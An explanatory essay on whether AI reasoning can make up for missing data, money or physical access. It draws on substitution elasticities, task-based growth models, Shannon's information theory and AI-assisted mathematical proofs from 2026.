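# Can reasoning substitute for missing data, money or physical access?

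## The question and the inputs involved

Almost everything people make or discover depends on several inputs, such as reasoning, information, money, equipment and time. Economists have long asked how far more of one input can make up for less of another, usually labour and machinery. AI raises the same question about reasoning, because machines now supply more of it than any university or company could get by hiring people, while laboratories and patients are about as scarce as before.

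How much the extra reasoning helps depends on the task. Mathematicians can find and check a proof without running experiments or waiting for anything to grow. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he found it working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean community certified the proof a day later. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a post on the community's blog, reports that by then dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted it.

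Insilico Medicine used generative AI to develop rentosertib, a candidate treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In September 2026 the drug had only just entered a phase III trial, as Pacheco (2026) reported in *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. Such trials enrol 300 to 3,000 patients and take one to four years, and fewer than a third of the drugs that enter them move on, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. As of October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had not given full approval to any drug discovered or designed by AI. Better reasoning may well have produced a better molecule, but researchers still have to test it in patients to find out whether it helps them.

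### Reasoning, data, money and physical access

Reasoning, or cognition, is the processing of information that a person or AI system already has. It includes inferring, planning, designing and calculating. Data is information about the world, and missing data has to come from outside the reasoner.

A lack of data can be mistaken for poor reasoning. Del-desiran, a Novartis drug for a rare muscular dystrophy, looked promising, and the company's chief executive predicted peak sales of $5 billion a year. Then a late-stage trial missed its goal and the company lost $30 billion in market value, as KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* recounts. Many capable people had thought hard about the drug, including investors with a lot to lose. They didn't have the trial result, and it's far from obvious that they could have predicted it by thinking harder.

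Money means funds and whatever they readily buy, such as equipment, materials and other people's labour. Physical access is the ability to handle materials, run instruments, make things or be present at a place. These categories are hard to separate. In a drug trial, money pays for clinics, the clinics give access to patients, and the patients yield the data. All of this takes time, and money can shorten only some of it.

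Reasoning also costs money, because AI systems need computing power, or compute, to train and run. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal system had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down and carries a $1 million prize. The company's AI agents took about 88 hours and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens, the fragments of words in which language models produce text. They wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they attempted. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that this total would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model on general sale. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes work alone would cost about $6.5 million, several times the prize. OpenAI's actual costs are unknown because it used an unreleased model, so these figures give only a rough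 idea of scale.

Machine reasoning itself costs money, so using it to save money makes sense only if it costs less than what it replaces. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing rumours that others had resolved two of the famous prize problems, and Willison wonders whether knowing that a solution exists may now be enough to prompt millions of dollars of spending. Even in pure mathematics, a little outside information can help people decide which problems to work on.

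### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes when more of one makes up for less of the other. A household with a wood stove and an electric heater can stay warm when it runs short of logs by using the heater more. Two inputs are complements when each is of little use without the other, like a left and a right shoe.

Most pairs of inputs are partial substitutes, and how well one replaces the other can change as more of it is used. A delivery firm that plans its routes better burns less fuel, so planning substitutes for fuel up to a point. Once the routes are as short as the streets allow, more planning saves nothing, and the firm can't deliver parcels without fuel, however good its plan. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution. When it is below 1, the scarce input, also called the bottleneck or weak link, caps output however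 plentiful everything else becomes.

Even for a single task, whether reasoning can substitute for data depends on how much data there is to begin with and how much reasoning people have already applied to it.

### Three ways to meet a shortage

Reasoning can replace a missing input. For example, someone without a ladder can work out a tree's height by comparing its shadow with the shadow of a stick of known length and doing a little arithmetic.

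Reasoning can also get more out of the inputs available. A tailor who plans the pattern layout carefully cuts the same suit from less cloth, but still needs some cloth.

Reasoning can also help someone acquire the missing input by earning it, finding it or persuading somebody to provide it. For example, a baker with no savings can write a convincing business plan and get a bank loan. The bakery still costs the same, but the baker now has the money.

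People who disagree about "substitution" often have different senses of the word in mind. If one person says that a sufficiently clever AI system could develop a drug without a laboratory and another calls this absurd, the sceptic is probably picturing the system deducing from first principles how a molecule behaves in a human liver, which would be replacement. The believer may be picturing the system hiring a contract laboratory by email, which is acquisition. Both can be right, and they can argue for a long time without noticing that they mean different things.

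The differences matter because each route has different limits. Replacement works only where the answer more or less follows from the information the reasoner already has. Economising can reduce the amount needed only to a minimum set by the material itself, such as cloth, cells or fuel. Acquisition leaves the required amount unchanged, so the baker's loan has to cover the whole shortfall. It also usually depends on other people, who may refuse, question the request or take months to reply. Success by one route is little evidence of success by another. For example, a system's ability to prove theorems doesn't show that it can persuade a bank to lend.

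### Marginal returns to intelligence

The marginal return to an input is the improvement from adding more of it while everything else stays the same. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes applying this idea to intelligence. He gives the example of an air force that needs both planes and pilots, where hiring more pilots does little good once the planes have run out. For any task, he suggests asking "how much does being smarter help with this task" and over what period.

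Amodei guesses that five factors limit or complement intelligence. One is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals take time to grow, hardware takes time to build, and scientists often have to run experiments in sequence because each depends on the last. A big project may therefore have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce. Another factor is the need for data. Particle physicists have many theories but lack the accelerator results to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by speeding up construction of a bigger accelerator.

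He uses "intrinsic complexity" for things that are hard for anyone to predict, such as chaotic systems. If a small initial error $\delta$ grows like $\delta e^{\lambda t}$, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size $\Delta$, then the forecast lasts for a time $\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln(\Delta/\delta)$. Each tenfold gain in precision lengthens the forecast by the same amount, so a millionfold gain adds only six times that amount.

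The remaining factors are constraints from humans and physical laws. Amodei's human constraints include legal requirements on clinical trials, people's reluctance to change their habits, and the behaviour of governments. He adds that an AI system with good values would not want to break laws or harm people to get its way, while a system without them would again raise the issue of risk. The strength of the human constraints therefore depends partly on what the system is willing to do. The physical constraints include the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

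Money is missing from the list, perhaps partly because Amodei assumes that much of the spending has already happened. His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed, on the same computers that trained it. He also argues that many important biological discoveries came from scrappy projects, and takes this as a sign that ingenuity matters more than concentrated resources.

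His "intelligence" is wider than reasoning, too. It covers learning and creativity as well as planning, and the systems he imagines can use the internet, order materials, control laboratory equipment and give directions to people. With so much access built into the definition, it is less surprising that intelligence turns out to be good at getting things done. (Amodei reuses the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay, to fix the level of AI whose dangers worry him.)

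Amodei's boldest prediction is that the other factors will limit intelligence heavily at first, but that over time intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors". He accepts that some of them will never disappear and that physical laws are absolute. His examples mix all three ways of meeting a shortage. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, which replaces an input. They might choose their experiments better and so need fewer rounds, which economises on an input. Or they might build a bigger accelerator and collect the data, which acquires the input, but slowly.

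He guesses that powerful AI could make major discoveries in biology at least ten times as frequent, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, because experiments take time and scientists must repeat them some minimum number of times to learn what nobody can deduce.

Amodei's evidence for the tenfold figure is indirect. The same few researchers tend to make the big discoveries repeatedly, which points to skill over luck, and some discoveries could have been made much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Some of that time was spent waiting for data, though, because biologists worked out what the CRISPR sequences were for only in the 2000s, when they had enough viral DNA on file to match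 against them. Amodei calls his predictions guesses, and he runs a company that sells the input in question. Still, the framework doesn't depend on these numbers, and it works just as well if the true multiplier is two.

### Two expectations

Amodei takes a position between two views of what very capable AI would do. One is that a sufficiently intelligent system can get whatever else it needs. People who hold this view see a shortage of money or data as one more problem for intelligence to solve. They reason that humans began with no laboratories, telescopes or banks and worked out how to get them, so a mind that plans and persuades better than humans should get them faster. In the extreme version, the "Singularity", superior intelligence builds on itself and overcomes every scientific and engineering obstacle within days or even seconds. Amodei rejects this version because hardware and biological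 experiments have physical limits. His objection doesn't rule out a milder version, in which experiments still take time but a capable enough system will find a way to have them done. On this view, a list of what an AI system lacks today is not very reassuring, since it describes only where the system starts.

The opposite expectation is that other inputs soon become the limit. People who hold this view think mostly about complements. If thinking takes up a tenth of a project's time, making it ten times faster shortens the project by 9%, and making it instantaneous shortens it by only 10%. Amodei credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matthew Yglesias with raising this as a serious concern, though he doubts that either fully holds the view. Biologists similarly object that AI can analyse their data better but can't give them more data or cleaner data. Amodei replies that he means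 a virtual biologist, which would design experiments and get them run by controlling laboratory robots or by telling people what to do, as a professor does with graduate students. A sceptic can accept this and still object that the number of robots and graduate students, and the time cells take to grow, would limit progress.

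## How economists measure whether one input can replace another

The elasticity of substitution between reasoning and other inputs, written σ (sigma), largely determines how soon robots, graduate students and slow-growing cells would hold back a very capable AI system. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021) credit the concept to John Hicks in 1932 and, independently, to Joan Robinson in 1933.

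Take a firm that uses K machines (K stands for capital) and L workers. It rents each machine at a price r and pays each worker a wage w. If wages rise relative to rents, the firm will want more machines per worker, and σ measures how far it goes:

$$\sigma=\frac{\text{percentage change in }K/L}{\text{percentage change in }w/r}$$

If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of renting machines, and a firm responds by using 5% more machines per worker, its elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5. A haulage firm that needs exactly one driver per lorry can't change that ratio, so its σ is 0. If machines and workers were interchangeable, σ would be infinite, because the firm would drop whichever cost more.

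When σ is below 1, the input that has become relatively more expensive takes up a larger share of a firm's spending. The firm with σ = 0.5, for example, pays 10% more for labour relative to machines but has shifted its mix by only 5%, so wages now make up more of its spending. When σ is above 1, the input that has become more expensive takes up a smaller share.

### A hundred times more reasoning

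To get from prices to output, economists need a formula for what the inputs produce together. Robert Solow wrote down the usual one in 1956, and Kenneth Arrow and colleagues popularised it in 1961:

$$Y=\left[\alpha K^{\rho}+(1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Y is output, K and L are the amounts of the two inputs, and α is the weight of K, a number between 0 and 1. The exponent ρ (rho) is σ rewritten to simplify the algebra. It is negative when σ is below 1 and positive when σ is above 1. When σ is 1, ρ is zero and the formula is undefined, so economists use its limit, $K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$, known as the Cobb–Douglas function.

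Economists call this the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. A firm that minimises its costs will choose $K/L=\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{w}{r}\right)^{\sigma}$, so a 1% change in relative prices changes $K/L$ by about σ%, whether the firm has one machine per worker or a thousand. Constant elasticity is a convenient assumption, and nobody has shown that it holds for real firms over such a range.

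Nothing in the formula requires L to be workers. Let L be reasoning, and let K be everything else a project needs, such as data, equipment and laboratory time. Fix K at 1 and give the two equal weight, so α = 0.5. With L = 1, output is 1 whatever σ is. Here is what happens as reasoning grows and nothing else does:

| σ | ρ | Output at L = 10 | Output at L = 100 | Output at L = 1,000,000 | Ceiling |
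|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 30 | about 250,000 | none |

The ceiling comes from the negative exponent. At σ = 0.5 the formula is 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L), and with K = 1 and L = 100 that is 1/0.505, or about 1.98. As reasoning (L) increases, the 0.5/L term shrinks towards zero and the result approaches 1/0.5 = 2. For any negative ρ the ceiling is $\alpha^{1/\rho}$ times K, so only more K can raise it.

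Output can have a ceiling that is too far away to matter much. At ρ = −0.2, output can never pass 32, but a hundredfold increase in reasoning raises it only to 6, and reaching even half the ceiling takes about 14,000 times the original amount of reasoning. Pointing out that a project has a bottleneck is therefore not very informative without a rough estimate of σ.

Unfortunately, we can learn little about it from small changes. With 10% more reasoning, output rises by just under 5% in every row of the table, including the rows that end up at 2 and at 250,000.

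### What the estimates for machines and workers show

Economists estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, from how the mix of inputs responds to prices, because that mix is far more sensitive to σ than output is. This is still hard, because prices aren't the only thing that changes the mix. If factories buy more machines while wages rise, the cause may be the wages or the invention of a better machine. Peter Diamond and colleagues proved in 1978 that economists can't separate the two causes using a history of output, inputs and their marginal products without further assumptions.

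Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, estimated that σ for US manufacturing as a whole is between 0.5 and 0.7. They compared plants in places with different wages, using wage differences unrelated to the plants' technology. Local climate causes some of these differences because it affects how many people want to live and work in a place. Within a single plant, their estimate of σ was lower, roughly 0.3 to 0.5.

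The gap arises because production can also shift between plants. When wages rise, plants that rely heavily on machines gain a cost advantage and take customers from plants that rely on workers, so the country uses more machines per worker even if no plant changes its methods. Oberfield and Raval attribute about a third of all substitution to this shift. Hendrik Houthakker had found an extreme case in 1955, in which every plant uses machines and workers in fixed proportions (σ = 0) but the economy as a whole behaves as though σ were 1.

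This supports a common objection to bottleneck arguments, that elasticities rise as people reorganise production. When Oberfield and Raval also let the available technology change in response to prices, the elasticity was between their main estimate and 1. Even a small rise in the elasticity can raise the ceiling a lot. With equal weights, the ceiling is 2.8 at σ = 0.6, 32 at σ = 0.83 and 512 at σ = 0.9, and there is no ceiling at σ = 1.

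Gechert and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates of σ from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9, but they think most of the studies overstate it. Researchers usually discard a negative estimate as nonsense, while an equally large error in the other direction looks plausible and gets published. If this happens often, the least precise estimates should also be the largest, and they are. Correcting for this lowers the average to 0.5. Favouring the studies with the best methods lowers it further, to 0.3, with 0.6 as the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.

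Which methods are "best" is a judgement call, as they admit, and Thomas Piketty, among others, has estimated elasticities well above 1. But most of the evidence suggests that the inputs are complements, and the correction has a large effect. In the worked example, lowering the elasticity from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the ceiling from 512 to 2, and lowering it further to 0.3 reduces the ceiling to about 1.3.

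Labour includes physical work as well as thinking, and some capital is computers, so σ between capital and labour doesn't measure how easily reasoning can replace another input. The estimates also describe small changes. Oberfield and Raval define theirs as a first-order response to prices, and the wage gap between two American towns is far smaller than a hundredfold increase in available thinking. Economists can extrapolate from one to the other by assuming that σ is constant, but it may not be. Estimates now exist for thinking and computing power in AI laboratories, which is a closer match, but there is no general estimate for reasoning and the physical world.

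### Saturation

Kording and Marinescu (2025) use the manufacturing figure anyway in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, and Ioana Marinescu, an economist, wanted a model in which both economists and AI researchers could express their views. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers work that people or AI can do remotely, and a physical sector, which covers work that needs a person or machine to be present. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, however much thought they require.

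Total output then follows the same formula as before:

$$Y=\left[\tau P^{\rho}+(1-\tau)I^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

P is the output of the physical sector, I is the output of the intelligence sector, and τ (tau) is the weight of P. If ρ is negative and P stays fixed, total output levels off at $\tau^{1/\rho}P$ as I grows. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. Kording explained it to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, with the example of restacking books on a table. A cleverer person might find a quicker way to restack them, but there is a limit to how fast hands can move books.

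The limit on output doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. If the supply of AI doubles every six months instead of every two years, output approaches the same limit sooner. Forecasts that infer economic growth directly from growth in computing power overlook this limit.

How high the limit is depends on ρ, for which there is little evidence. Kording and Marinescu say that nobody has directly measured the elasticity between physical and intelligence output. They use 0.6, the middle of Oberfield and Raval's range, because they think capital resembles a physical input and labour resembles intelligence. That seems doubtful for factories in particular, where many workers are employed to handle physical objects.

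They also offer more general evidence that intelligence has diminishing returns. The number of researchers keeps rising while the progress each one makes falls by 8 to 10% a year. Cognitive ability stops rising with pay among the very highest earners. American adults surveyed in late 2024 reported time savings from generative AI that came to about 1.4% across all workers. All of this fits diminishing returns, but it fits other explanations about as well. Research may be slowing because the easy discoveries are gone, and the survey, taken two years after the first popular chatbot, mostly measures the effects of early chatbots.

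A more basic reply is that P can grow. The amount of capital that American businesses use grew by 3.4% a year from 1987 to 2024, and AI systems that designed better robots or ran factories well could speed that up. The ceiling would rise with P. Kording and Marinescu treat physical inputs as nearly fixed compared with AI, which is reasonable for a few years and less so for a few decades. They also say that output could grow without limit on a fixed physical base only if physical and intelligence output are substitutes, or if technology keeps turning physical tasks into virtual ones.

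### Research as a list of tasks

Kording and Marinescu treat all physical work as one category. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, considers the separate tasks within a research project, some of which AI might do and others not. He opens with Amodei's question about the marginal returns to intelligence and tries to make it measurable.

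In his model, research consists of many tasks, such as choosing a hypothesis, running an experiment and analysing the results. People can do all of them, while machines, which include microscopes as well as AI, can do a share γ (gamma). M is the machines' average productivity at the tasks they do. θ (theta) measures how strong the bottlenecks are and is equivalent to ρ above. When θ is negative, poor performance on a few tasks limits the whole project, and θ = −1 corresponds to σ = 0.5.

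A laboratory with a fixed budget spends it on whatever mix of people and machines gives the fastest progress. Let C be the amount of work a dollar buys from a machine, relative to what it buys from a person. C rises in proportion to M. From Jones's equation for the rate of progress (his equation 8), the laboratory's speed compared with that of a laboratory without machines is

$$\left[\gamma\,C^{-b}+(1-\gamma)\right]^{-1/b},\qquad b=\frac{\theta}{\theta-1}$$

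With θ = −1, b is one half and the formula becomes $1/\left(\gamma/\sqrt{C}+1-\gamma\right)^2$, which gives these multiples:

| Share of tasks machines do (γ) | Machines 10 times as cost-effective | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 90% | 6.8 | 28 | 100 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 84 | 10,000 |

If machines can do half the tasks and are a hundred times better at them than people, progress speeds up by a factor of 3.3. Making the machines infinitely better raises that factor only to 4. If the machines stay a hundred times better than people but can do 90% of the tasks, progress is more than eight times as fast as when they can do 50%. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can take over matters more than how well it does them.

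Unlimited intelligence on half the tasks multiplies progress by 4, while unlimited reasoning in the earlier example only doubled output at the same σ, because the laboratory can now shift its budget. Removing the bottleneck on the automated tasks doubles progress. Those tasks also no longer cost anything, so the laboratory can spend all its money on the other half, which doubles the effort behind each of them and doubles progress again. This second doubling happens only if money can buy more of what is scarce. If the remaining tasks consist of waiting for mice to grow old, progress only doubles. With the same constraint, automating 90% of the tasks makes progress 10 times as fast instead of 100.

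For small improvements, Jones finds that the gain from smarter machines equals the size of the improvement times machines' share of research spending. About two-thirds of research spending in rich countries goes to people. If the remaining third all went to machines, making them 3% better would speed up progress by about 1%. The actual gain is smaller, because much of that third pays for buildings and materials. The gain also shrinks as machines improve, because with θ negative, spending shifts away from whatever has become cheap and machines' share falls.

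Jones's multiples are lower because his examples start from a laboratory that already spends a third of its budget on machines. Making all of those machines infinitely productive speeds up progress by a factor of 2.25. If AI does only half of the machines' work and equipment such as centrifuges and telescopes does the rest, making the AI infinitely productive gives a factor of 1.44. For a tenfold acceleration, AI must take over about half of the tasks that people now do, however intelligent it is. If it takes over 60% of them, the machines must also become about 100 times as productive. At 80%, about 10 times is enough.

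Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make discoveries in biology at least ten times as frequent. If θ is about −1 in biology, that would require AI to do roughly half or more of what biologists do now. An AI system that sends instructions to graduate students hasn't automated their work, because the students still do it.

Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated θ in 2019 for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was negative in all of them, and the typical value was close to −1. Their estimates come from differences between the people on research teams, so they may not apply to machines. Jones also argues from experience that after a huge gain on one important task, the other tasks still limit the pace of research. Inverting the matrix for one large regression would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, yet economics hasn't sped up by anything like that factor.

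A sceptic about bottlenecks could accept all of that and reply that a regression program does one thing, while AI might do almost everything. The table supports this reply, because with unlimited intelligence, going from 90% of tasks to 99% raises the limit from 100 to 10,000. It also suggests that ordinary benchmark scores are a poor guide to how much AI will speed up research. They usually report the percentage of questions a system gets right, and in that average a wrong answer doesn't limit the value of the right ones, so 90% and 99% look close.

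### Weak links across the economy

Faster research in one field still has to make its way through an economy with bottlenecks of its own. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, ask how much richer everyone would be if some tasks became free and unlimited overnight. If those tasks now account for a share s of the economy and nothing else changes, output rises by the factor

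$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Software is about 2% of US GDP. At σ = 0.5, free and unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2%, and at σ = 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer, by less than 1%. They also apply the formula to all cognitive work that could be done from a computer, which they estimate is a third of GDP. Making that work unlimited raises GDP by about 18% at σ = 0.3 and by 50% at σ = 0.5, and more than triples it at σ = 0.75. The result depends heavily on σ, which economists have trouble measuring.

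The result also depends heavily on the assumption that nothing else changes. The formula leaves programmers idle once software is free to produce, though they would presumably do something else. If the money and people released could all move to the remaining tasks, as they do in Benjamin Jones's model, the gain from free software at σ = 0.5 would still be small, at about 4%. The bigger omission is that free software would spread into tasks that people now do without it. Jones and Tonetti present the calculation as a warm-up and let the range of automated tasks grow in their full model.

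Their σ is the elasticity between tasks, which nobody observes directly. They reason that it must be lower than the elasticity between capital and labour, because a firm facing higher wages can also hand more tasks to machines. They also note that a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing were a good substitute for everything else, that share should have risen as computing got cheaper.

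Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had used machines only for the tasks they had already automated by 1950, 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened, even with machines improving as fast as they did. Most of the benefit came from moving more tasks to machines, much as Benjamin Jones's model would suggest. The estimate is shaky, however, because they relied on an OpenAI research tool to find out which tasks firms had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic". If automation went half as fast as the tool reported, the estimated gap between how quickly machines and people improve falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

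Long-run growth depends on whether there are tasks machines can never do. Suppose machines become infinitely good at 95% of tasks but can never do the other 5%. With σ = 0.3, output rises to about 3.6 times its old level, and from then on the economy grows only as fast as people get better at the remaining 5%. If machines can eventually do everything, no remaining task holds back output, and growth explodes. A low σ can delay this explosion in the model but can't prevent it.

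They simulate a slow version and a fast one. In the slow version, automation continues at its historical pace, and by 2060 incomes are only 13% above where steady growth would have taken them. In the fast version, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, and in the March 2026 draft growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. In May, Charles Jones (2026) put that growth rate at 13% in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk at Stanford. The result for free software was still 2%.

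Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how strongly they think weak links limit growth. Bayesian Investor, who had heard Jones speak, also disagrees with him about timing in a reply, *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because automation will come sooner than Jones assumes.

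The two sides agree on more of the model than their forecasts suggest. Charles Jones expects AI to change the world more than the internet did, and thinks growth could explode once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He expects that to take decades, but adds that weak links may make the risks arrive sooner. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a commentary on his work, notes that health could improve in ways that GDP largely misses. Better estimates of σ would help less than hoped in predicting when growth might explode. They would show how much the tasks that AI can't do hold everything else back, but the forecasters mostly disagree about how many of those tasks will be left in 2040.

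## Problems whose answer is already in the material at hand

Some work is limited almost entirely by reasoning, because the worker already has everything the answer depends on. In a newspaper sudoku, for example, the printed numbers allow only one solution, so someone who is stuck just needs to think harder or longer. If the printer leaves out too many numbers, several solutions fit, and nobody can tell which one the setter intended. Gary McGuire and colleagues showed in 2012, by exhaustive computer search, that a sudoku needs at least 17 starting numbers to have a single solution, so even a perfect solver given 16 can only list the possibilities.

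A question is determined when the material at hand leaves only one possible answer, and undetermined when it leaves several. Reasoning can settle a determined question. For an undetermined one, it can list the possible answers, judge which are likelier and suggest what to look for next, but settling the question takes new evidence. The two kinds are hard to tell apart because, in either case, clever people may study the material for years without finding the answer. The investors who misjudged del-desiran, the muscular dystrophy drug, probably faced an undetermined question, while the mathematicians who failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis faced a determined one.

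### How long a secret message has to be

Ciphers make a good test case because Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out in 1949 when an intercepted message contains enough information to be deciphered. In a simple substitution cipher, the sender replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, using the same replacements throughout the message, and the list of replacements is the key. There are 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. Someone who knows nothing about the key therefore faces $\log_2(26!)\approx 88$ bits of uncertainty, which Shannon called entropy, as much as in 88 tosses of a fair coin.

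A codebreaker can reduce the uncertainty because English is predictable. A letter picked at random from 26 carries 4.7 bits of information, but a letter in real English carries only about 1.5, because the letters before it give so much away. The difference, 3.2 bits, is the redundancy. Most wrong keys turn the message into gibberish, and each extra letter exposes more of them, which removes about 3.2 bits of uncertainty. The unicity distance is the length at which none is left:

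$$n_0=\frac{\text{key entropy}}{\text{redundancy per letter}}=\frac{88}{3.2}\approx 28\text{ letters}$$

Several readings fit a message much shorter than 28 letters. A five-letter message with no repeated letter could be any English word with five different letters, such as "bread" or "shirt". The expected number of wrong keys that still produce sensible English is about $2^{88-3.2n}$ for a message of n letters, so wrong readings become very unlikely well above 28 letters. At 40 letters, the expected number is about one trillionth.

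The figure of 28 is approximate. The textbook *Cryptography* assumes that English is 75% redundant, which gives about 25 letters. The lecture notes *Information Theory* (2005) give 22 by ignoring letters that never occur in the message, because the codebreaker doesn't need to know what those stand for. The calculation also assumes that the codebreaker knows the type of cipher and has unlimited computing time.

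People have come close to the limit. The Playfair cipher, which encrypts letters in pairs, has an estimated unicity distance of about 23 letters. George Lasry solved a 50-letter Playfair challenge on the day it appeared. Magnus Ekhall later solved a 30-letter one nearly five months after it was published, and then a 28-letter one within about two months.

A one-time pad has no unicity distance. Its key is a random string as long as the message, and the sender uses the key once and then destroys it. Each extra letter adds 4.7 bits of uncertainty about the key and removes only 3.2, so the codebreaker's uncertainty grows with the length of the message. Every possible message of the right length has a key that produces it from the intercepted text, so "attack at dawn" and "attack at dusk" fit equally well. A computer that tried every key would produce a list of all messages of that length, which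 it could have generated without the intercepted text.

### What processing can add

Shannon's theory includes a general result about this, the data-processing inequality. Let X be what someone wants to know, Y the material they have, and Z anything they work out from Y. Then

$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y)$$

where I(X;Y), the mutual information, is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. The reason is simple. Anyone who has Y could produce Z themselves, so Z can't tell them anything about X that Y didn't. If a camera recorded a car's number plate as a grey smudge, software can draw crisp digits over it, but the crispness comes from knowing what digits usually look like, and the digits may be wrong.

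Y has to include everything the reasoner knows, though. A codebreaker knows English, and without that knowledge even a long message would be undetermined. A language model has been trained on a large part of what people have written, so a question that is undetermined for a person with one old letter may be determined for a model whose training also included histories of the period. That extra knowledge is still data that somebody collected earlier.

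The inequality uses Shannon's measure of information, which describes an observer with unlimited computing power. By that measure, a mathematical proof contains no information, because the axioms already imply every theorem that anyone can prove from them. People have limited computing power, so mathematicians can still learn from a proof, and recovering two large prime numbers from their product is hard even though the product determines them.

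Yilun Xu and colleagues (2020) dropped that assumption in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They start with a set $\mathcal{V}$ of the prediction methods an observer can actually use. The usable information in Y about X is the improvement in the observer's best prediction of X when Y becomes available:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\to X)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(X)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(X\mid Y)$$

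The two terms on the right are the lowest average errors, in bits, that any method in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve, first without Y and then with it. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible method, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller set, processing can increase the usable information. For example, decrypting a message makes it readable to people who couldn't read it before, without changing the total information.

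In *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), Marc Finzi and colleagues try to measure how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, leaving out whatever looks random to that learner. By their measure, a purely mechanical calculation can create something worth learning. This fits the way a chess program can become very strong by playing against itself, starting from a page or two of rules.

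Neither theory offers a way to decrypt a one-time pad message without the key. The ciphertext is statistically independent of the message, and material that is independent of the answer contains no usable information about it, whatever methods the observer has.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics comes about as close as any field to having all its material at hand. Even so, reasoning from the standard axioms can't settle some statements, such as the continuum hypothesis about the sizes of infinite sets. But several famous problems turned out in 2026 to have answers that follow from the axioms.

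Paul Erdős's unit distance problem of 1946 asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. On May 20 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by finding an infinite family of arrangements with $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. For a million points, $n^{0.014}$ is only about 1.2, so nobody was likely to notice the effect by drawing points and counting. For 80 years mathematicians had lacked an idea for a construction, and the model's search supplied it. Mathematicians then checked the proof and wrote a 19-page companion paper.

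The Jacobian conjecture was disproved in a similar way. The conjecture was that if a map built from polynomials passes a certain test at every point, another polynomial map can undo it. By July, people working with Anthropic's model Fable had a counterexample in three dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. Everything needed to check the answer had been available for decades, but people had lacked a good way of deciding where to look.

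The Riemann hypothesis shows that data can do little to solve this sort of problem. The hypothesis is that a certain class of solutions to an equation all lie on one line. *Levent Alpöge’s AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026) recounts that people had already checked more than 12 trillion of these solutions and found every one on the line. That much evidence would satisfy almost any experimental scientist, but it doesn't prove the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many solutions and the next one might be an exception.

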